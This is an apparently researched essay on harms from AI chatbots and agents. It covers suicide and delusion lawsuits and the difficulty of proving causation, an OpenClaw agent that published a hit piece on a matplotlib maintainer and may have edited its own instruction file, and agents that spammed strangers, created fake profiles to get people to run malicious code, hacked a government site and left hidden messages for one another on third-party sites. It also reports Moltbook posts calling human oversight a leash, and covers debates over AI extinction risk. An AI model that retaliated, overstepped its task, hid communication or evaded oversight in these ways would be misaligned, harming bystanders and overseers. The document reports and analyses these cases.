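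Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, probably because they did not know it was false. Ratings were below average when people had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues imagined a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At Claude's rate, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorting reality, or 532,000 a week. That could mean 532,000 people having one such conversation a week, or 76,000 people having one every day. These are estimates of how many people would be exposed to the risk, not how many would be harmed, and they assume that the chatbot behaves like Claude, that its users resemble Claude's and that the ratings contain no errors.

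In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for users rather than conversations. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. With the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI then reported, the first two rates correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, assuming one account per person and accurate detection. The estimates don't measure how many of these people were in crisis because of ChatGPT.

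EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice* points out that the same report described GPT-5 as safer than GPT-4o in conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance. But GPT-4o remained available for several more months, including while Bowen Wan was using it.

Rates are much higher among users of companion apps. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. In 63.2%, the user did something that can indicate excessive reliance, such as deferring to the companion on an important decision. Harm was observable in 12 transcripts (10.5%). The researchers defined harm broadly, to include damage to well-being or relationships, and some transcripts cover months of conversation. People who donated transcripts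 may also differ from other users.

### Why causation is hard to establish

Many users of a popular chatbot would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 81,000 of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2026 would die by suicide in a year. A 2019 review of international studies, led by Hannah Jongsma, found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year, which would mean about 240,000 among the same users. Many of these people would have discussed their troubles with a chatbot beforehand. A few dozen lawsuits are therefore not enough to establish that chatbots have raised the overall rate of suicide or psychosis.

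A great deal of harm could go undetected in the same numbers. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 800 more people would die each year, but nobody could distinguish the increase from ordinary changes in national death rates.

Distressed people also seek out chatbots. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, told Psychiatric Times that he expects companies to argue that heavy use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. He compares the problem to the long debate over whether cannabis causes psychosis or people who are becoming psychotic use more cannabis.

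The court cases differ on whether the user had a known mental illness beforehand. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a Californian with bipolar disorder who alleged in July 2026 that ChatGPT had deepened his existing delusions. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) covers the case of a boy in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say that he had no history of mental illness and that three months of conversations about philosophy with ChatGPT turned toward nihilism and death. The absence of a diagnosis makes an illness independent of the chatbot less likely but does not rule it out, because families and doctors can miss one.

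An earlier illness does not rule out the chatbot as a cause either. If Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts at 11, ChatGPT did not create them, but he lived for another five years. Whether ChatGPT caused his death depends on whether he would have died that spring if it had responded differently.

Whether ChatGPT caused Wan's death depends on whether she died because she stopped her medication and whether she would have stopped without the chatbot. Sudden unexpected death affects about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, according to Bored Panda's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. The average risk in any four-week period is therefore about one in 13,000, so her death is unlikely to have coincided with stopping the drug by chance. This reasoning is weaker because reporters and lawyers look for striking cases and her own risk may not have been average,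 but the test after her death also found far too little of the drug in her blood. It is harder to know whether she would have stopped taking it without ChatGPT. She already worried that the drug would affect her speech in job interviews, and the chatbot at first recommended that she see her doctor. But if the logs show what her parents allege, it later did much to help her stop and to calm her doubts.

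Chatbots may also have saved lives. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. In a randomized trial, Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. These findings do not show that an ordinary chatbot prevents deaths, and the students could not know how they would have felt without Replika. But court records are one-sided, because people do not sue when a chatbot helps them stay alive.

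Chatbots have probably contributed to some deaths and delusions. In several cases, the logs reportedly show a chatbot supporting a dangerous plan over days or weeks, and experiments have found that flattering replies change how people judge their own conduct. No available figure shows how many people chatbots have harmed in this way, or whether they harm more people than they help.

### What study could settle it

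The most convincing study would be a very large randomized trial. Researchers could not ethically give people a chatbot they believed to be more dangerous, but a company introducing a new safeguard could give it to a randomly chosen half of its users first and later compare hospital admissions and deaths between the two groups. The trial would require secure links to health records and a plan to stop early if one group did clearly worse.

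A trial would have to be very large to detect an effect on suicides. Suppose 9 in every 100,000 people with the safeguard died by suicide in a year, and the risk without it was 10% higher. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 18 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the largest AI companies have that many users. A trial that measured emergency admissions for psychosis or self-harm could be smaller, because these are more common than suicides.

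A cheaper option is to compare people who died or entered hospital with similar people who did not, matching them by age, diagnosis and earlier suicide attempts. Researchers would check whether the first group's chatbots had more often endorsed delusions or failed to discourage self-harm. Matching cannot account for every difference, but this design would include the comparison group that studies of delusional spirals have lacked. Companies hold most of the necessary logs, and Moore and colleagues have asked them to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

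Either study would measure an average effect. Even if a trial showed that a safeguard prevents one death in ten, a court would still have to decide whether it would have prevented Adam Raine's death.

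## What changes when an AI agent acts on people who never chose to deal with it?

Kevin Roose opened the conversation with Sydney himself and could have closed the window at any time. Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT, so it could have harmed her only through her son. An AI agent can reach strangers directly, as one did in February 2026 when it published an attack on the character of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its work.

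Shambaugh investigated the case in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, has reprinted several of them.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, free charting software downloaded about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had brought a surge of poor proposed code changes, and the volunteer reviewers were struggling to keep up. The project therefore required a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understood it.

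MJ Rathbun was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, a free program that people use to run agents on their own computers, often with little supervision. The agent submitted a change meant to make part of matplotlib faster. Shambaugh, who had reserved the task for beginners, closed the request. He had spent longer describing the task than he would have needed to do it himself, because he wanted to teach newcomers how to contribute.

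The agent then searched his past contributions and the wider web for information about him. On 11 February it published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and mixed real details with invented ones. It claimed that he felt threatened by an AI that could do his work and that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent linked to the post in a comment under the closed request, writing, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable".

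The agent later apologized in the discussion and in another post, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. The matplotlib team eventually decided that the change was too fragile to accept from anyone.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw about the attack sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to its post without his account of events. Then the technology site Ars Technica ran a story containing quotations attributed to him that he had never written. It withdrew the story and admitted that AI had produced the quotations.

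### How far did the owner steer it?

The agent's owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the owner usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it to "act more professional" and left it running, and it was still active six days after the attack.

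OpenClaw agents get their personality from a text file called SOUL.md, which they read at the start of each session and can edit. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. The file contained nothing about retaliation. The owner did not know when the lines about backing down and free speech had appeared, so the agent may have written them itself.

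In his last post, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. The agent was publicly active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. It researched and wrote faster than a person could by hand.

This makes it very unlikely that a person wrote the post. It is weaker evidence that nobody asked for the post, because the owner could have sent a one-line instruction at any point in those 59 hours. Nobody else has seen the private messages, and the owner has an obvious reason to play down their part. The owner could also have made up the published file.

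Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether the owner ordered the attack, since either someone has an easy new way to harass people or software attacks people who get in its way. One reader of his blog objected that talk of autonomy lets people pass off deliberate harassment as an accident. The reader is right that the difference matters for blame, because an owner who ordered the attack would be guilty of ordinary harassment, even if the tool was new. The owner's account is that nobody wanted the attack, but that the owner had given up the chance to read the post before it was published. Many more people could make that mistake than would deliberately try to ruin a stranger's reputation.

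### Harm to people outside the conversation

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 reported incidents from two public archives into 12 kinds of failure. The most frequent, with 261 incidents, was "boundary violation", in which an agent does more than its user asked. They placed the attack on Shambaugh in this category. The agent's task was to contribute code, but it attacked a volunteer's reputation.

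All 12 kinds occurred both when a person took part in each step (453 incidents) and when the agent took the lead (242 incidents). Greater autonomy mainly changed the form of the failure. The harm more often reached people who had never used the agent and was harder to undo. In one case, an agent trying out a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user.

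These counts do not show how common each failure is, because the archives contain only what someone noticed and reported. Wang and colleagues also checked a random sample of the records the search had skipped and found that 8.2% belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 incidents.

The attack on Shambaugh did social damage, unlike the lost place on the waiting list. The agent appealed to a norm that many programmers share, that a project should judge code on its merits, and so turned some of them against him. This fits Symons and Abumusab's idea of social agency, whether or not anything in the software resembled resentment. The attack was also ordinary behavior for an aggrieved programmer, and the models behind the agent had probably learned from many posts by such people. None of this settles whether the attack foreshadows a loss of human control.

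### How agents write about people

Agents also read text written by other agents. MJ Rathbun's owner said the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened about two weeks before the attack. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) studies how agents on Moltbook describe people, using an archive of about 1.1 million posts and as many comments from 103,408 accounts.

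The researchers searched the posts for sentences that generalize about humans and had GPT-5.1 label them. Of these, 5,248 judged people's competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality, and 5,695 described people in other ways. More than two-thirds of the judgments concerned competence, and 73% of all the judgments were negative. Typical complaints were that people are slow, forget things or cannot check an agent's work. The negative share that the study reports over time is lower, at 40% to 46%, probably because it includes the descriptive sentences.

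A few posts went further, including one that called human supervision a leash and a security weakness. Replies to it endorsed the idea that agents should not depend on human attention. Xu and colleagues also looked at 36 posts that had comments and referred to people with words such as "meatbags". Commenters repeated the word in 11 of those threads.

Such talk was rare, with the candidate sentences coming from 14,729 posts, or about 1.4% of the total. People may also have written some of it. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. Repeating an insult in a reply does not show that an agent has adopted a hostile attitude, let alone that it will act on one.

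Nobody knows what MJ Rathbun read on Moltbook or whether it had any effect. But unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent that can edit its own instruction file could copy a phrase from another agent's post into that file and then follow it in every later session.

### Unsolicited emails and fake profiles

More agents began approaching strangers in the second half of 2026. The platform iLands, which opened on 27 July, lets people create agents with their own goals, which can sell services to pay for their computing. Within weeks, these agents were emailing journalists, lawyers and academics. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists some of their offers, including a fact-check for $20 and descriptions of what surveillance cameras show. The philosopher Jeff Sebo received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning Sebo's research, and most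 asked for money in some way.

Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that one agent offered the computer scientist Toby Walsh a portrait for $20 and said the payment was vital to its survival. Another agent asked the researcher Adrian Barnett for data on possibly fraudulent papers. Barnett refused because the data were sensitive and could have ended up anywhere.

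Many of the messages were polite. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes one that identified its sender as an AI and ended with "no is a complete answer". Each message is easy to delete, but iLands listed more than 81,000 active agents in late September. If each agent wrote to one stranger a day and each recipient spent 30 seconds on the message, the messages would take up more than 675 hours of people's time every day.

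Some tasks can lead an AI agent to write to strangers. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reports receiving an email from a sender that identified itself as a Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The sender said its rules barred it from using its operator's identity and from claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. Recipients cannot easily check whether such a description is true.

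Agents behaved much worse in a security test the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI’s agents created fake online profiles to target real people* reports that the agents contacted real people and tried to persuade them to run malicious code. Ten of the 122 test runs included actions the institute had not authorized. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

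Anthropic replied that the institute had removed the models' safeguards and set no specific limits on their internet use. The test is therefore poor evidence of how often a commercial product would do this. But the people the agents contacted had not agreed to take part in any test.

During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents also disobeyed their instructions by leaving messages for one another on other people's websites. The sites included a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal sites of Polish technology workers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

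### Would agents drive harder bargains?

Companies also want agents to negotiate for them, which the economist Daron Acemoglu expects will make bargaining harsher. In *Two Models for Agentic AI* (2025, reprinted in Gulf Times), he argues that people rarely insist on the lowest possible price because a bad reputation would lose them future business, and because most lack the nerve or the desire to be so aggressive. An agent feels no embarrassment, and its developer could train it never to give way.

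Suppose a machine part costs the seller $60 to make and is worth $100 to the buyer. Any price in between benefits both, and two people might settle on $80. A buyer's agent that never pays more than $61 takes nearly all of the gain if the seller has no other customer. But sellers can use agents too, and theirs might never accept less than $99. The table shows what each side gains.

| | Seller compromises | Seller never gives way |
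|---|---|---|
| Buyer compromises | Buyer $20, seller $20 | Buyer $1, seller $39 |
| Buyer never gives way | Buyer $39, seller $1 | No deal, so both gain nothing |

This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Let *q* be the share of sellers who never give way. A buyer who never gives way gains 39(1 − *q*) dollars on average, and one who compromises gains 20(1 − *q*) + *q*. Never giving way gains the buyer more as long as *q* is below 0.95. If 95% of buyers and 95% of sellers never gave way, about 90% of negotiations would fail, even though both sides could have benefited from every one.

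The result depends on how extreme the demands are. If the hard-liners left the other side $10 instead of $1, taking a hard line would be the better strategy only until half of the other side adopted it, and a quarter of negotiations would fail. The example also leaves out competitors and repeat business, both of which make stubbornness more costly.

Most experiments suggest that language models do not bargain like this unless someone tells them to. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that models reject low offers, as people do, unless they are instructed to care only about their own gain. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons of models and people, including one in which GPT-3.5 shared money more fairly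 than people did. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people conceded less and were refused more often.

A Claude agent ran a real office vending business for three weeks. Wang and colleagues report that customers talked it into giving away goods and setting prices to zero until the business went broke.

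One study fits Acemoglu's prediction better. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers could exchange only numbers. The AI buyers all opened at $225,000, the lowest price available, while people opened near $230,000, the middle of the range in which a deal was possible. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini also consistently closed at $225,000. But GPT-4.1-mini tended to concede early, so holding firm does not explain its results. The models were also small and are now out of date.

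*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that negotiating agents could work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use it to their advantage. Their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, so an owner might do well against other people's agents by telling their own agent to start with a very low offer.

Acemoglu's argument concerns agents that someone has made uncompromising, so the mildness of ordinary models does not refute it. That mildness does show that the harshness would come from an owner's or developer's choice rather than from an agent's lack of embarrassment. A manufacturer that bargains harshly with the same supplier every month will soon be known for it, even if an agent does the negotiating, but an anonymous owner has much less to lose. Companies may also use agents for deals too small to be worth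 a human negotiator's time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that both the gains and any systematic errors would then spread across many transactions.

### Who answers for an agent?

Shambaugh could not identify the person who ran MJ Rathbun and who was, in principle, responsible for what it did. Anyone can set up OpenClaw without registering, and Moltbook required only an unverified X account. The agent's owner had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. OpenClaw was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, where no company could shut it down. A court might have helped identify the owner, but few volunteers would go to court over a blog post. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to the people who run them.

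According to a later comment from MJ Rathbun's account, an owner cannot discipline an agent as a boss disciplines an employee, because the owner can only add a note to its instructions. Shambaugh found the comment confused. Its argument is wrong because the owner could also have switched the agent off, deleted the post or taken away its access to the blog, which is more control than a boss has over an employee.

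Knowing which company is responsible does not always help the people affected. An OpenAI agent researching public health spending broke into an Australian government website on 18 June 2026. The government has criticized OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell it, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. OpenAI has since said its agents' misconduct affected dozens of third parties. Outsiders often cannot tell that an agent was involved until the company informs them.

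A company can also cite its product's autonomy, as Timaite and Castelle warned. Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, told Sebo that a review had found no "human orchestration" behind the emails. That may be true, but the company had given its agents email and a reason to seek money. Tang also apologized, acknowledged the burden on recipients and added an unsubscribe link. A co-founder said that iLands could not guarantee that its agents would behave well.

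Developers have commercial reasons to consider outsiders last. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build products with AI agents. The developers generally dealt with risks to the product and the business before wider risks to society. Some worried that nobody could say who was accountable for an agent's actions, and many of their safeguards worked by making the agent less autonomous. All of them worked for one company, but other companies have the same incentive, because a stranger who receives an agent's email is not a customer.

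### Where the harm would fall

Volunteer projects are especially exposed because they accept work from strangers and make their decisions in public. A maintainer who expects a personal attack after every rejection may start accepting poor code or quit. A project can protect itself by closing to outsiders, but then beginners lose a way to learn. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes a hypothetical case in which agents write articles or professional exams for actuaries, whose magazine and exams also depend on volunteers.

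Small websites and forums that let anyone post face a similar choice. The teacher with the chemistry site could require visitors to log in, but that would also put off students with a quick question.

Agents may also make personal emails between strangers less effective. A message that discussed the recipient's work used to show that the sender had made an effort. Agents can produce such messages by the thousand, so busy people may stop reading them. Each recipient's choice would be reasonable, but a student writing to a professor for the first time would then get no answer. Nobody would have decided on this outcome, as with the meetings that Symons and Abumusab imagined.

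Attacks on reputation would do more damage to people less prepared than Shambaugh. He knew that his attacker was software, had already removed much of his personal information from the web, and had time to publish a reply. Even so, he worries that an employer's chatbot might find the attacker's post and repeat its accusations. It is unclear how often agents do this to other people. In November, Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents, and cited only Shambaugh's case.

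## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

When Matias was looking for cases of harassment by AI agents in November 2026, much of the public debate about AI was about human extinction. Some critics make the distraction argument, which is that concern about existential risk takes attention or resources from harms that AI does today, such as the harassment Matias was studying.

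### What the argument assumes

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses some of them up.
3. Present harms get less as a result.
4. Therefore, people should talk less about extinction.

The third premise does not follow from the other two, because talk of extinction could draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles about AI in a month, 10 about extinction and 90 about present harms. After a scare it prints 150, of which 45 are about extinction. One side could cite the fall in the share of articles about present harms, from 90% to 70%, and the other could cite the rise in their number, from 90 to 105.

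The conclusion also needs the premise that present harms deserve the attention more than extinction does. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could accept the first three premises and welcome the result.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument differently. Their version concludes that extinction talk distracts from present harms, but not that people should talk less about extinction. They list four effects that critics attribute to such talk: it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would harm efforts against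 present problems.

They find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data may reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the seven researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, so the group is not entirely neutral.

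The bill Newsom vetoed can also support the opposite view. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite it as a sign of how far extinction talk has influenced policy, because critics say such proposals turned the American debate toward speculative threats. A bill can take up months of lawmakers' time even if it fails, so this one may still have drawn attention away from present harms.

### Who has made the argument

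The argument became prominent in 2023, after leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper examining the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The same month, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the fear of extinction a ghost story that was hijacking attention from the problems that regulation needs to solve.

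Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that talk of extinction can draw money as well as attention away from present harms. They write for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They point out that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. They warn that research on emotional manipulation by AI can suffer when existential risk takes up much of the funding for alignment.

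This version of the argument applies most directly to companion chatbots, but it is not clear that the two kinds of research compete. Sycophancy is also a failure of alignment, since developers do not want their models to agree with falsehoods. The study that looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude came partly from Anthropic, where some researchers also warn of extinction.

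Bareis and colleagues searched the literature in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI. They found many bold predictions and questionable calculations, and almost no discussion of who owns the technology, what infrastructure it needs or how politics might affect it. They argue that public attention is limited and that resources used on one possible future are unavailable for other problems. They therefore want researchers to focus less on the worst conceivable outcome and more on how society uses AI now. The review is good evidence of weaknesses in the literature, but it does not measure whether that literature has drawn attention away from other problems.

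### Do companies spread the fear to avoid regulation?

Some critics go further and claim that AI companies promote talk of extinction because it helps them escape regulation. The distraction argument does not depend on this claim about motives, since even sincere warnings could distract people. Nor would proof of a cynical motive show that the warnings had distracted anyone.

There is some reason to think that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that people who promote AI and people who fear it both advertise its power, and that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate.

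The events of autumn 2026 count against the idea that the warnings are marketing. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the warnings led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as AI companies were preparing to go public. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose warning started the debate, left Anthropic two months before he would have received his stock. According to Big Technology, people who speak out can also gain from book deals and podcast appearances, but this does not make their warnings false. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products.

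Companies can also weaken rules on chatbots more directly, by helping to write them. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that the technology industry has heavily influenced many state bills. Some became law in 2026 with wording that exempts most of the popular chatbots. This kind of lobbying does not require talk of extinction, but it probably works best when few people are watching. Companies could therefore benefit from the public's preoccupation with extinction even if they did nothing to encourage it.

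### What headlines about extinction do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the third premise on individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits, while the fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

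Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms.

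| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Repeated in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction talk distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but five of the six are positive. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough for three or four to pass the usual significance test by chance. After they corrected for this, only the increase of 0.18 remained clearly significant. The drop of 0.42 in perceived impact just missed the threshold (p = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). This drop is the best evidence for distraction in the data, but it did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger but included no British participants.

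Overall, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as concluding that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. This conclusion is more cautious than the paper's title and fits the evidence better.

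The experiments measured opinions rather than attention. Participants rated each risk separately, so rating one as serious did not require them to rate another as less serious. They also read five headlines once, whereas the distraction argument concerns months of coverage. The paper mainly discusses bias, misinformation and job losses as immediate harms, so the results may not apply to emotional dependence on chatbots.

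### Policy, searches, followers and funding

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. Grunewald examined five kinds of evidence for signs that present harms had received less attention after extinction became a major news story that spring.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Grunewald gives the summit less weight because an international summit naturally focuses on global dangers.

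Google searches for well-known critics of present harms and their organizations mostly held steady or increased. Grunewald also estimated how searches about existential risk affected other searches, after allowing for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

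Critics of present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before, and their organizations continued to receive money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than any of its earlier grants to the group. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

The last kind of evidence is a comparison with environmental issues, where concern about climate change might have distracted people from air pollution. Deaths from air pollution have fallen as a share of all deaths worldwide, but Grunewald acknowledges that this could have happened even if climate change had been a distraction.

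Together, these findings make it unlikely that support for addressing present harms fell suddenly in 2023. They do not show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing quickly that year, so present harms could have gained attention while receiving a smaller share of it, as in the example of the newspaper. The estimates from search data also depend on the assumption that nothing besides general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic.

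Neither study settles whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms in institutions with limited space, time or money. A newspaper has one lead story a day. A legislature has a fixed number of days in session, although several committees can work at once. A foundation can increase its budget, but it may have promised the money years ahead. An experiment on readers cannot show how an editor or a committee chair chooses between topics, and Grunewald's figures on policy and funding have no comparison group. A better test would compare the number of articles, hearings and grants about chatbots just before and after sudden news about extinction, across many such events.

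Arvind Narayanan, who criticized Microsoft's response to Sydney, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought the evidence did not support the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, either in individuals' opinions or among the campaigners who influence policy. In his view, the groups concerned with extinction and those concerned with present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they have been reluctant to work together.

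### The surge of autumn 2026

The largest test of the argument so far began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reported that the post had more than 115 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% unless regulation became stronger or the companies slowed down together.

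The surge had other causes besides the resignation. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had hacked another company over the summer. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown (*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, The Straits Times).

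Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The pollsters asked about survival directly, and people can be concerned about an outcome without expecting it. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

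The poll also provides some evidence against distraction. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, although a difference that small could easily be chance. If the scare had made people forget about everyday harm, both figures should have fallen. But these questions are broad, and the answers could hide a drop in attention to chatbots specifically.

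Some commentators repeated the distraction argument during the surge. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) said that the warnings distracted from harms such as data center pollution and job losses. Prospect's list of existing risks adds low-quality AI content, intellectual property theft and poor conditions for the people who prepare training data. Neither list includes delusional spirals or emotional dependence on chatbots. The social harm from chatbots competes for attention with other present harms as well as with extinction.

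Action on chatbots was well under way before Coxon resigned. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported in June that New York's legislature had passed a ban on companion chatbots for minors. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a U.S. Senate committee had advanced four proposals to protect children online, including from chatbots.

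The lawsuits do not seem to have slowed after the resignation. Ten days later, NPR counted at least 75 against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, and a family sued Google over Gemini in November. However, lawyers prepare such cases over months and can file them whether or not the public is paying attention.

It is harder to tell whether the surge delayed legislation. The House of Representatives was in recess until November and most state legislatures had finished their sessions, so a lack of new laws that autumn would be weak evidence of a delay. The 2027 sessions will be a better test, because lawmakers will have to divide their time between chatbots and the most powerful models.

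### How 272 experts ranked the risks

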